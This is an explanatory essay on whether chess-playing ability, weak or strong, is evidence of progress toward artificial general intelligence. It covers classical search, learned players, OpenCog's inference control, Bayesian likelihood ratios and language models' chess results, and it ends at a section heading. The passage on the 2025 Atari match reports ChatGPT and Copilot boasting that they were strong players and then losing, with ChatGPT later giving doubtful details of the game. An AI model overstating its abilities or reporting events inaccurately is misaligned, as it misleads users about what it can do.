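# What Playing Chess, Badly or Well, Shows About Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence

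## How machines play chess, and why the question of general intelligence arises

Computer chess is the study and construction of programs that play chess. It began in the late 1940s with designs on paper, and the best programs overtook the best human players around 2000. From the start, people have disagreed about how much a machine's play shows about intelligence in general.

A research team might spend several years on a system that it hopes will eventually learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks people can, then show a visitor the system playing chess. The system might play poorly, making only legal moves but losing many pieces, or it might play well enough to beat a master. Either way, the visitor learns that the system can play chess at about that level. It is much less clear whether the visitor learns anything about how far the team is from its goal. Wang (2007), in *Artificial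 General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field last updated in February 2026, remarks that when people credit a general system with some capability, they have often seen one instance of it and not proficiency across most cases.

Chess raises the question of general intelligence because people have to think to play it well. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, gave this as one reason for starting with chess. He expected that a skilful machine would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that people who watch a machine play superb chess also tend to assume it is clever at other things, because a person who plays that well probably is.

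### Narrow AI, general intelligence and general architectures

Researchers later settled on vocabulary that mostly follows Shannon's second option. A narrow AI system is built to do one kind of task. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel listed chess-playing first among typical narrow tasks, before medical diagnosis and driving. They granted that some narrow programs were extremely successful, but observed that the chess programs of the time were good at chess but not at logical reasoning in general.

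Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and perform the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can, including ones its makers did not foresee. Learning is an important part of this definition. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted such a system to learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and to get better at new types of problem as it encounters more of them.

Researchers disagree about what "general" means, which affects whether an AGI must already be able to play chess. Under a popular definition, one of several that Wang lists, an AGI can solve every problem that humans can solve, which would include playing a decent game of chess. Under another, which Wang and Goertzel proposed in 2007, it "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". A system that has never seen a chessboard could meet that standard, as long as it would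 learn the game if taught.

A team that wants to build an AGI may start from a general architecture, a design meant to support many abilities with the same parts for memory, reasoning and learning. OpenCog is an example. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes its newest version and the systems that led to it. OpenCog's direct ancestor, Novamente, kept its knowledge in a single store called Atomspace, a network whose links can join more than two items and can point to other links. Processes for logical reasoning, evolving small programs, finding patterns and allocating attention all worked on that store. In 2008 the developers released large parts of Novamente as open-source software under the name OpenCog. If a system of this kind played chess as its designers intend, it would use the same parts that it used for everything else.

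A chess program doesn't need such breadth. Goertzel recalls that as a teenager he was greatly impressed by a program that played checkers better than he did, and then puzzled by the implication that quite simple algorithms can often perform tasks that seem to require general intelligence in people. The chess algorithm is a good example, and it is short enough to follow in full.

### How a classical program chooses a move

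A chess program stores where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few other facts that the rules depend on, such as whether the king has moved. It then uses the rules to list every legal move, about 30 in a typical position by Shannon's figures. This is enough to play legal chess, which Shannon called trivial, but a program that picks the first move on the list, or a random one, will play extremely badly.

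To play chess well, a program has to look ahead. Each legal move leads to a new position with its own legal replies, and so on, forming a branching structure called the game tree. In principle a program could find a perfect move by following every branch to the end of the game and working backwards, but Shannon showed that there are too many branches for any program to do this. One move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a typical game lasts about 40 moves, so there are something like $10^{120}$ lines of play from the starting position. A machine that checked a million lines per second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

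So the program stops after a few moves and estimates. The evaluation function is a formula that turns a position into a score, with positive numbers good for White. Shannon's illustrative version was

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,\Delta(B+N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,\Delta W + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

where each $\Delta$ is White's count minus Black's: of kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights, pawns, weak pawns ($W$) and available moves ($M$). (The 200 for the king is just a number larger than everything else put together, so that no amount of material can make up for checkmate.) Suppose White has an extra bishop, Black has two extra pawns, White has one more weak pawn than Black, and White has five more moves available. The score is $3 - 2 - 0.5 + 0.5 = +1$, about a pawn in White's favour.

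A formula like this is a tuned heuristic, a rule of thumb that people have adjusted for one task. Shannon admitted that the 0.5 and the 0.1 were rough guesses, and later programmers worked for years to improve them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its evaluation still had this form but with many more terms, including ones for trapped pieces, king safety and pawn structure. Stockfish's developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

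The remaining step is to get from the scores of future positions to a choice of move now. The method is minimax, and it rests on the assumption that the opponent will reply as strongly as possible. Plaat works through a tree with three moves for one side and three replies to each. With White to move, it looks like this:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three possible replies | What White can count on |
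|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

Black wants a low score, so each of White's moves is worth only the minimum of its row. White takes the maximum of those minima, which is 2, and plays B. Moves A and C could each score 6, but only if Black blunders. A deeper search alternates between minimum and maximum in the same way, level by level, back to the current position.

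Pruning skips work that cannot change the answer. Once the program has found that B guarantees 2, it can rule out C after finding that the first reply to C is worth only 1, and skip the other two replies. With ideal pruning, a program can find the best move in a tree of a million end positions by examining on the order of a thousand of them, so it can look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

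Deciding when to stop the search requires chess-specific care. If the search stops just after White has captured a queen, the formula gives White a huge advantage that disappears when Black recaptures on the next move. Programs therefore keep searching captures and checks until the position is quiet, and only then apply the formula.

A programmer adapting a chess program to checkers could keep the minimax search but would have to replace the move rules and the evaluation function. Plaat notes that an evaluation function that awards points for a queen is useless in a game without queens.

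### Players that learn and players that write

A learned player replaces the handmade formula with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers come from training. One way to train the network is self-play, which Silver and colleagues used to produce the program AlphaZero. Given a position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. It starts with random numbers and plays against itself, using a search to pick its moves. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The improved network then plays the next games. The designers supply the rules and the training method, but no piece values.

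The other source is existing games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position, about 15 billion scores in all. They trained a network to predict the scores. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted score, without searching a tree. Recent versions of Stockfish combine the old and new approaches. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, note that these versions evaluate positions with a neural network while keeping largely the same classical search.

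A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works by predicting the next piece of a text, and it plays chess by writing its move. In the simplest arrangement, the text is the written record of the game so far, and the model continues it. Ruoss and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, this way. Newer models often write out some reasoning before giving a move, and they usually play through a harness, software that gives the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. The harness in *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) lets the model request the current board, request the list of legal moves, or submit a move as a short string such as "e2e4", meaning from square e2 to square e4.

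Nothing in the model guarantees that the string it writes is a legal move, or even a move. Kolasani and colleagues had models play an opponent that moved at random, and counted a game as lost if the model repeatedly failed to produce a valid action. Models without special training in reasoning lost about 72 percent of their games this way, compared with 24 percent for models with such training. A classical program never loses this way because it chooses from a list of legal moves.

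### Measuring strength and weighing evidence

The usual scale for comparing players is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that comes from results against rated opponents. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. If a player has rating $R$ and the opponent $R'$, the player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R' - R)/400}}$$

Suppose a player rated 1800 faces one rated 1600. The exponent is $-200/400 = -0.5$, and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, so $E = 1/1.316$, or about 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points over a hundred games. The conversion table in the rating rules of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure. Under those rules, the rating of an established adult player below 2400 changes after a game by 20 times the difference between the actual and expected scores.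 A win would raise the 1800 player's rating by $20 \times 0.24$, or 4.8 points, and a loss would lower it by 15.2.

A chess rating depends on the opponents faced, so ratings from different pools are not directly comparable. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had a Lichess rating of 2895 from games against humans but 2299 from games against other programs, a gap of almost 600 points for the same player on the same site. Any single rating for a general model therefore calls for caution. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201, and gave 2730 as the median grandmaster's rating in fast games on Lichess. Stockfish's rating of 3652, which Dionisopoulos and colleagues report for April 2026, comes from a list of engines that play each other, so the difference between it and Gemini's 2201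 would not meaningfully predict the results of games between the two.

An Elo rating predicts the results of chess games. Whether those results are evidence for something beyond chess depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a street is wet in the morning with probability 0.95 after a rainy night and 0.05 after a dry one, the ratio is 19, so a wet street is good evidence of rain. Street lamps come on at dusk whether or not it rains, so their ratio is close to 1 and they provide almost no evidence about rain.

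The visitor at the demonstration has to judge from the chess whether the team is making progress toward AGI. One view is that neither weak nor strong play proves much, since a team can program weak play into almost any architecture and can get strong play by tuning the system's inference control for chess. Inference control is the part that decides which of the many possible reasoning steps to take next. Others hold that a general system must at least be able to learn chess, whatever else it can do. A more optimistic camp believes that building strong game players itself advances general intelligence, and cites AlphaZero and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A fourth view is that games are informative when neither the system nor its designers could prepare for them.

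## The argument that neither weak play nor tuned strong play proves much

In an October 2008 thread on a mailing list about AGI, Matthias Heger defended the claim in the title, *If your AGI can't learn to play chess it is no AGI*. Another subscriber replied that a program able to play two-player games in general would be an advance, but doubted that skill at chess alone showed much, because a program "could just be brute-forcing the answer with minimal intelligence".

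That reply concerns programs that play well. A fuller version of the argument also covers programs that play badly:

1. A chess result is evidence about a team's progress toward AGI only to the extent that the result is more probable if the team is making progress than if it is not.
2. If the system plays weakly: people can write a simple chess player for almost any architecture that runs programs. A team can therefore show weak play whether or not it is making progress.
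3. If the system plays strongly: people can get strong play out of a reasoning system by tuning its inference control for chess. A team willing to do that work can therefore show strong play whether or not it is making progress.
4. So neither weak play nor strong play, taken alone, says much about progress.

The opening statement just puts the idea of a likelihood ratio into words. The disputable part is how easily people can produce each result on an architecture with no general ability.

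### Weak play from find-and-replace

Playing chess at a low level requires the move rules, a way of counting pieces and a short look ahead, and a very limited architecture can support these. *A 2-ply minimax chess engine in 84,688 regular expressions* (Carlini, 2025) describes a program that plays using only find-and-replace on text. A ply is one move by one side, and a regular expression is a pattern for finding text, more flexible than a word processor's search box. The program is a list of 84,688 of these patterns, each with instructions for replacing what it finds. Applying them in order turns a text description of the board into a description of the board after the computer's reply.

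Carlini first built a simple computer out of text patterns, then wrote the chess program to run on it. The computer's memory is one long text containing a stack of values and a set of named variables, and each instruction is a few text replacements. The instruction that puts a value on the stack, for example, finds the line that marks the top of the stack and inserts the value just below it. To make some instructions conditional, Carlini had a failed test change the marker at the start of the text. Every later instruction looks for that marker, so none of them has any effect until another replacement restores it. The list of replacements runs once from beginning to end, so the machine can't loop and lacks the full power of an ordinary programming language. Carlini instead wrote out every repetition in full, which works because choosing a chess move takes a limited amount of computation.

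The chess program on top of this is mostly what one would write in any other language. For each of its possible moves, it must generate all the opponent's replies to check that none captures its king, which would make the move illegal. It then only has to score those replies to get a minimax search two plies deep. As a shortcut, the program doesn't remove illegal replies that leave the opponent's own king in check, so it occasionally guards against a move the opponent could not make.

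Carlini checked the program with 2,000 lines of tests covering several thousand games. He describes its moves as valid and "not entirely terrible". He calls the project entirely pointless, and nobody takes it as progress toward AGI.

*Can a Bayesian spam filter play chess?* describes an older experiment in the same spirit, which used a real spam filter, a program that sorts messages by their word statistics, rather than a purpose-built chess program. The experimenter had noticed that people seeing such a filter work for the first time are tempted to imagine that it understands their email, and chose chess because it is a popular gauge of intelligence.

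A programmer could do much the same with OpenCog by storing a small chess player as a procedure and having the system run it, while the parts for reasoning, learning and allocating attention did nothing. The visitor from the earlier example would see the same legal but poor chess whether those parts worked very well or not at all.

### What the reasoning system in OpenCog does

Strong play takes more explaining because people naturally assume that a general system that plays well must be reasoning well. OpenCog does much of its reasoning with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a component that draws conclusions from uncertain knowledge. According to *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019), an item of knowledge in OpenCog can have a truth value, which gives the item's probability and the system's confidence in that probability. An inference rule takes items with truth values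 and produces a new item with its own truth value.

Deduction is the easiest rule to follow in detail. Suppose the system has an estimate of how many As are Bs and of how many Bs are Cs, and needs to estimate how many As are Cs. Assume that once you know whether something is a B, learning that it is also an A tells you nothing more about whether it is a C. Then ordinary probability theory gives

$$P(C \mid A) = P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid B) + \bigl(1 - P(B \mid A)\bigr)\,\frac{P(C) - P(B)\,P(C \mid B)}{1 - P(B)}$$

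where the fraction is the probability of C among things that are not B.

In an invented chess example, let A be the positions in which White's knight attacks the black king and queen at once, B the positions in which White can win the queen, and C the positions that White goes on to win. Suppose that 80 percent of As are Bs, that 90 percent of Bs are Cs, and that over all positions B has probability 0.1 and C has probability 0.5. White then wins $(0.5 - 0.09)/0.9$, or about 0.46, of the positions outside B. If the same win rates hold within A, White wins $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.46$, or about 0.81, of the positions in A.

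PLN counts as a general reasoner because nothing in the formula is specific to chess. A single step takes little computation, but useful conclusions usually need many steps, and at each one the system has to choose a rule and the items of knowledge to apply it to. OpenCog's rule engine could work forward, picking items and rules at random and seeing what followed. It could also work backward from a target conclusion, looking for rules that would produce it, then for rules that would produce any missing premises, until it reached items already in its store. Neither procedure by itself determines which of the many available steps are worth taking.

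### Why control is the hard part

Choosing those steps is inference control. Goertzel and colleagues call it the biggest challenge for PLN and for every other logical reasoning system. Linas Vepstas, an OpenCog developer, wrote to colleagues in 2019 that finding long, correct sequences of rules runs into "a combinatorial explosion", and that he was starting to think the rule engine was a strategic mistake. Nil Geisweiller, the lead developer of PLN, replied that building a tree of inferences is almost exactly equivalent to writing a program. Writing programs is hard too, he said, but another part of OpenCog managed to do it and produce useful models.

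If that is right, a person who works out which inferences PLN should make in chess is more or less writing a chess program in an unusual language.

Some invented numbers show how much such a person can contribute. Suppose that PLN picks a move by a chain of eight inference steps, with 20 options at each step. The number of possible chains is

$$20^8 = 25{,}600{,}000{,}000$$

At a million chains per second, trying them all would take a little over seven hours for each move. A programmer who knows chess could add control rules that discard all but two options at every step. The rules might have the system consider captures and checks first, or ignore the far side of the board when its king is in danger. That would leave $2^8 = 256$ chains, which would take about a quarter of a millisecond to try.

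Cutting the number of options is easy in itself. A rule that kept two options out of 20 at random would be just as fast. But if only one of the chains leads to the best move, a random rule would keep the right option with probability 0.1 at each step, and the whole chain would survive with probability $0.1^8$, or one in a hundred million. A chess-specific rule that keeps the right option 95 percent of the time preserves the chain with probability $0.95^8$, about 0.66. Both versions use the same PLN, with the same formulas. The entire difference in play comes from the chess knowledge in the control rules, and a person put it there. (In a real position several chains would probably lead to a good move, which would make the contrast less extreme.)

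*Patterns of Cognition* (Goertzel, 2021) gives a more formal account that makes the likeness to chess programs easier to see. It treats reasoning of this kind as a series of decisions. At each stage the system is in some state, chooses from a set of feasible actions, gets a reward that depends on the action, and moves to a new state. It can choose the action with the best immediate reward, or it can estimate the total reward of whole sequences of actions, which requires exhaustive search or sampling. A chess program faces the same choice and deals with it by searching a few moves ahead and then applying an evaluation function. A learned policy could in principle do that job for PLN, but Goertzel thought the reinforcement learning methods of the time were "not particularly useful" for the states and rewards he had in mind.

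Experience with game programs suggests that the control rules may not need much game knowledge if the computer is fast. A contributor to *AI-completeness*, a discussion on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, argued this from Othello, where sufficiently powerful computers needed only a few conceptual ideas to surpass people. In close endgames, the correct move often had no intelligible reason behind it except that it worked, and the contributor saw similar chaos in the chess endgames that computers had solved completely. The abstract of the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion of computer chess at a major AI conference, attributes AI researchers' lack of appreciation for the field partly to the success of brute force, which seemed to leave little reason to work on anything else.

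A system can also be tuned for chess through its training data, without hand-written rules. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, so its basic design is about as general as any now in use. Its strength at chess came from those scores. Another team could use training data in the same way to make a general architecture play strong chess.

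### How little is "little"

Likelihood ratios can make the argument's conclusion more exact. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the architecture will become generally intelligent if the team goes on developing it, and let $E$ be what the visitor observes. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

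so the odds after the demonstration are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose that the visitor starts by giving $H$ a probability of 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9. The probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses, since nobody has measured them.

| What the visitor observes | Probability if $H$ is true | Probability if $H$ is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of $H$ afterwards |
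|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak play from a hard-coded player | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 10% |
| Strong play after tuning for chess | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 11% |
| The team tunes for strong play and fails | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | about 5% |
| The system learns chess from its rules alone | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | about 57% |
| The system tries to learn chess from its rules alone and fails | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 | about 4.5% |

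Almost any competent team can hard-code a weak player, so seeing one leaves the odds of $H$ at 1 to 9. Tuned strong play is slightly more probable if $H$ is true, assuming a promising architecture is somewhat easier to tune, so seeing it raises the odds to 1 to 8. If the system instead learns the game from its rules alone, the odds become 12 to 9, and the visitor should think $H$ more likely than not.

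The row for failed tuning shows that the visitor can sometimes learn more from weak play than from tuned strong play. If a team spends a year tuning its system for chess and the system still plays poorly, the visitor has learned something, because most teams would have succeeded. But its games might look much like those of a hard-coded weak player, so the visitor needs to find out what the team was trying to do before interpreting them.

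It also matters whether people programmed the weak play. Kolasani and colleagues' language models could request a list of legal moves from the harness, but they had to choose and submit a move themselves. Those without special training in reasoning lost most of their games because they failed to produce a valid action. When one of them plays legal but poor chess, we have no reason to ignore it just because people could have hard-coded such play. The same applies to a system that reads the rules and writes its own small chess program.

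The figure of 57 percent depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that a system making no progress toward general intelligence would still learn chess from its rules, which may be too low. AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and a training method for board games. If a team could install something similar in any architecture, the 0.05 might have to rise to 0.3. The ratio would then fall from 12 to 2, and the visitor's final probability would be 18 percent. The result is therefore strong evidence only if the system also uses its learning parts for other things and the team did not shape them for games. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has proposed a measure of intelligence that similarly adjusts for what designers supply.

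How much a failure to learn should count against a system is also disputable. Under the cognitive synergy hypothesis, general intelligence appears only when several components work together. A half-built system on the right path could then still fail to learn chess, perhaps with probability 0.8 rather than 0.4. The ratio for a failure would be 0.84, and the probability of $H$ would drop only from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent.

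A critic could object that people can prepare a system for practically any task they know about in advance, so by the same reasoning no result on such a task would ever count. Most of this is true, but it hardly refutes the argument, which applies to more than chess. The probabilities in the table depend on how the system came to play as it does, and they would be similar for a school exam if the team had prepared for it in the same way.

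### Control that a system learns for itself

The argument that strong play proves little assumes that people control which inferences the system makes. It would be weaker against a system that learned for itself which inferences are useful in chess, particularly if what it learned also shortened its reasoning in another field. Chess-specific tuning could not explain the improvement in the other field, because a rule about checks and captures does not help prove theorems.

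OpenCog's developers have long wanted control of this sort. In *inference sketching as a means of inference control* (2018), Goertzel sent colleagues what he called speculative ideas for guiding PLN by sketching proofs. The main plan, though, has been to learn from past inferences. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) briefly describes how this works. The system uses the inference steps so far, together with the purpose and setting of the reasoning, to estimate the probability that a given next step would lead usefully toward the goal. As an invented example, suppose the system's records contain 200 similar situations for each of two rules. Deduction helped in 30 of its 200 situations, and the other rule helped in two. The estimates are 0.15 and 0.01, so the system tries deduction first.

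Goertzel and colleagues describe how such a system could improve over time. It makes simple inferences on simple tasks, searches the record for sequences of steps that worked, and reasons about why they worked. It then uses the results to build new sequences for slightly harder problems, and repeats the process. They consider this simple in concept but say it needs significant scale to succeed. They also suggest mining the written reasoning of language models for useful patterns. If a team did that with chess, the visitor would have to ask how much of that writing was already about chess.

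Goertzel (2019), in *AI for Theorem-Proving 2019*, reported that he and Geisweiller had been applying the idea to commonsense reasoning, and a little to genomics. He believed it should also be valuable for proving theorems, and hoped that patterns from commonsense reasoning would help with mathematics and vice versa. Tuning cannot explain that sort of transfer, but in 2019 it was only a hope. The 2020 paper mentions a prototype in the version of OpenCog then in use. In October 2023 Goertzel and colleagues still listed learned control at scale as a focus for the next phase of research on Hyperon, the newest version of OpenCog.

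Hyperon's developers had made more progress on generating inferences than on choosing among them. Geisweiller reported that a few lines of code in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, were enough for a brute-force reasoner that could work in any direction, from premises to conclusions or back. Such a reasoner could easily start on the 25.6 billion chains in the eight-step example. But the developers were still waiting for a core part of MeTTa that would let a person or a program prune or prioritise options during the reasoning. Hand-written chess control of the kind in the example would need this too. So the claim that tuning would make Hyperon play strongly rests on the arithmetic of pruning and on the record of other chess programs. It is plausible, but nobody had obtained that result with PLN on Hyperon.

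### What a port to a general architecture does show

Getting chess to run on a general architecture is still a narrower achievement, which shows that the design can express the rules, keep track of a game and choose moves in a reasonable time. Carlini's first version took about 30 minutes to reply and used 10 gigabytes of working memory. He cut this to between one and ten seconds and about 300 megabytes, partly by deleting variables as soon as the program had finished with them. A team that could not make similar reductions on its own architecture would have found a weakness in the design.

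Some OpenCog demonstrations were useful in this way. In 2016 a humanoid robot called Han used PLN to work through some basic syllogisms. Goertzel later described the logic as trivial and the work as mostly an exercise in systems integration. In a later project, a robot called Sophia guided people in meditation, first with a fairly simple chatbot script and then with OpenCog in control. Goertzel conceded that this was not a sophisticated use of OpenCog, but found that it let the team combine perception, action and language more flexibly than the script had. The developers learned from both demonstrations whether the parts worked together, though neither provides much evidence about $H$.

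Heger argued in the 2008 thread that if a programmer hard-codes the rules of chess, the system ends up in the same state, as far as chess is concerned, as if a teacher had explained them. This is a fair point about how well the system will play from then on, and it seems to count against caring how the system got the rules. But the visitor wants to know about the rest of the system. If it learned the rules from a teacher, it can probably learn the rules of another game, whereas the hard-coded version may need the programmer again.

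Chess can also be a good setting for studying how an architecture works inside, with no claim about playing strength. In *Hector*, Paulander used endgames to test an architecture in which a network of subgoals passes control from one part to another. One part handles king and pawn against king, where the aim is to get the pawn across the board and promote it to a queen. Another handles king and queen against king, where the aim is checkmate. After the promotion, control shifted from the first part to the second within a single move. Any ordinary chess program can win these endgames, so the wins themselves are unremarkable. Paulander wanted to see the handover between subgoals, which is difficult to inspect directly in most systems that learn to play well.

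## The view that a general system must at least be able to learn chess

A team can program almost any system to play chess weakly, so playing the game proves little about general intelligence. But Matthias Heger argued in October 2008 that a system that cannot learn chess, however long it practises, could not be an AGI.

### Heger's case

The aim of chess, to checkmate the opponent and avoid being checkmated, can be defined formally. Heger built on this in *If your AGI can't learn to play chess it is no AGI*. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and knowledge of the world outside the game gives a player no advantage. A system that knows the rules and can play practice games therefore has everything it needs to learn. If it still can't learn, it is "not able to solve certain solvable problems", and Heger thought that this alone disqualified it as an AGI.

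Other subscribers had said that a system would first need social and other experience of the world. Heger replied that such experience is not sufficient, because people have years of it and most still play badly when they take up chess, and not necessary, because chess programs have none and beat people. He also asked how a system was supposed to find out which experiences in which other fields it needed, if chess did depend on them.

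The remark about programs had less support in 2008 than it does now. The strong programs of that time relied on evaluation functions that people had tuned, so the experience they benefited from was their programmers'. AlphaZero later learned from the rules and its own games. *LLMs and path autonomy*, a blog post about planning in language models, notes that a follow-up program, MuZero, matched AlphaZero without having the rules, by learning how the game works through interaction with it. Some programs can therefore learn chess from the board and enough practice.

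Heger's general principle is harder to accept. He held that a system with all the facts sufficient to solve a problem must be able to solve it from those facts alone. But no student who knows the axioms of arithmetic can prove every theorem that follows from them. The rules of chess likewise determine the best move in every position, but in most positions nobody can work it out. Heger himself accepted that not everyone can become a good chess player or a good mathematician. A safer principle is that a general system must be able to reach, with practice, roughly the level that an ordinary person can reach from the same information. In chess, that means playing complete legal games without giving pieces away for nothing, which is well short of mastery.

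### Waddington's replies

Trent Waddington, another subscriber, asked how anyone would give the system its goal. Heger was content for a programmer to hard-code the rules, and Waddington replied that the programmer would then have to hard-code the goal too. He doubted that anyone could implement "Play good chess". Heger's formal definition of checkmate solves this problem for a dedicated chess learner. It helps less with a general system, which needs some way to take in any new task, because a programmer who hard-codes every goal is doing part of the system's job. Language models have since removed most of this difficulty, because a user can type the request.

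Waddington also had doubts about practice, because he had known people who learned chess by playing against GNU Chess, a free program, and then lost badly to the first human they faced. Heger was sure that anyone who learned to play well against computers would play well against people. Neither offered any data. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores fits Heger's view better, as its rating was far higher against people than against programs, though the two ratings come from different pools of players.

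Waddington asked how a system would learn chess in a completely different way from all the known ones, and complained that many people on the list seemed to think AGI was magic. Heger answered that it wouldn't need a new way. People learn chess mainly by playing it, he said, and an AGI would do the same.

### Playing, being able to learn, and being general

It is easy to run three claims together here:

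- An AGI must already play chess.
- An AGI must be able to learn chess.
- Any system that can learn chess is an AGI.

Heger's argument supports only the claim that a general system must be able to learn chess. It gives no reason to expect a system to play if it has never encountered the game, just as we wouldn't expect it of a person who has never seen a board. It also doesn't show that learning chess is enough to make a system general, since AlphaZero learned chess but could not have read a letter or planned a journey. The subscriber in the thread who suspected that a chess program might just be "brute-forcing" doubted that even a program able to learn two-player games in general would qualify.

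If the ability to learn chess is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, then failing to learn it is more informative than succeeding. A system that has had a fair chance to learn and failed is not an AGI, whatever else it can do, whereas one that has learned chess has met only one of many requirements. But a current system's failure is much weaker evidence that the same team won't build an AGI later.

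To have a fair chance of learning chess, a system must receive the goal and the rules in a form it can use, get practice it can learn from, and be able to communicate its moves. These conditions are demanding, and much of the disagreement about language models and chess is about whether the tests met them.

Language models are an interesting test case because their makers did not build them as chess engines, but their training text contains the rules, chess books and many games. Training ends before the match begins, so a model that loses ten games in a row will not normally play better in the eleventh. A match therefore measures what the model learned in training, and bears on Heger's claim only indirectly, in that training was an opportunity to learn chess.

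According to the blog post *Fair Go* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised language models for being unable to play chess despite having the rules in their data. The post replies that the rules define how the pieces may move but do not teach anyone how to handle an opening or an endgame. People learn that by losing, drawing and eventually winning, and language models have no comparable mechanism. This is a reasonable defence of weak play, and Heger would have agreed that practice is important. It does not excuse illegal moves, because the rules define which moves are legal.

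### An early model that played well

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an early language model that OpenAI released in September 2023, plays chess surprisingly well. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online leaderboard, rated it at 1643 in November 2026, based on 118 games. This is about the strength of Maia-1100, a neural network designed to imitate a human club player. 99.6 percent of its moves were legal on the first attempt.

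Related models did far worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on the same leaderboard. GPT-3.5-turbo, the chat model from 2022, has a rating of −500 and made legal moves less than half the time. (Ratings can be negative because only the differences between them matter.) GPT-4, which is stronger at most other things, has a rating of 6. By late 2026, no model that answered without first reasoning had overtaken GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-5.2 reached only 645 with its reasoning switched off.

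Experiments by Mathieu Acher in 2023 and the blogger Dynomight in 2024 had already suggested that language models could be surprisingly competent at chess. Kolasani and colleagues objected that such findings often relied on a few models, fixed game records for the model to continue, or idealised prompts. The objection is especially relevant to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a next-word predictor that may have seen many game records in training.

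The most likely explanation for its play is that it trained on many recorded games and kept the ability to continue them. The evidence for this is indirect. An older model beats newer ones that outperform it on other tasks, which general ability can't explain, so the cause is probably something more specific to chess, either in the training data or in the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The games also suggest that models draw on records. The Spectator reported that almost every game in a tournament of language models in August 2025 began with the Sicilian defence, presumably because people write about it so much. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes matches in which the models again all favoured the Sicilian and played about equally well in the opening. Differences appeared later, once the games had moved away from familiar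 positions.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct does more than recite recorded games. Two players soon reach a position that no record contains, and a model that could only repeat old games would then usually fail to produce a legal move. But the model did learn from an enormous number of other people's games, which is a different achievement from learning from the rules.

### The Atari match

In June 2025 ChatGPT lost a game of chess to Video Chess, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 games console. Hong's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* reports that ChatGPT had described itself as a strong player in a conversation with Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, and asked for a game. It said it would easily beat a program that looks only one or two moves ahead. Caruso set up the match with an emulator, software that imitates the old console, and wrote about the result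 on LinkedIn. Microsoft's Copilot later lost to the same program after a similar boast.

The match is anecdotal evidence. Caruso ran it informally, and Hong reports no repeated games, fixed prompts or comparison with other opponents. Some widely repeated details are even less reliable. In Hong's article, ChatGPT is the source for the statements that the Atari was in beginner mode and that ChatGPT mixed up rooks and bishops over about 90 minutes. When Hong first asked about the loss, ChatGPT treated the question as hypothetical, and it gave these details only after she sent it a link to a news story.

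Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, told Hong that chess is a search problem and that language models, which predict the next word, are not designed for it. That may be part of the reason ChatGPT lost, but it can't be the only one, because Ruoss and colleagues' network plays very strong chess without searching a tree, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct also works by predicting text. Hay also suggested, more usefully, that ChatGPT could probably win if it were allowed to write code and had a notepad for keeping track of the game. The result would then depend on whether the test allowed tools, and a model that wrote its own chess program would be demonstrating programming skill.

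### Do illegal moves reveal a missing world model?

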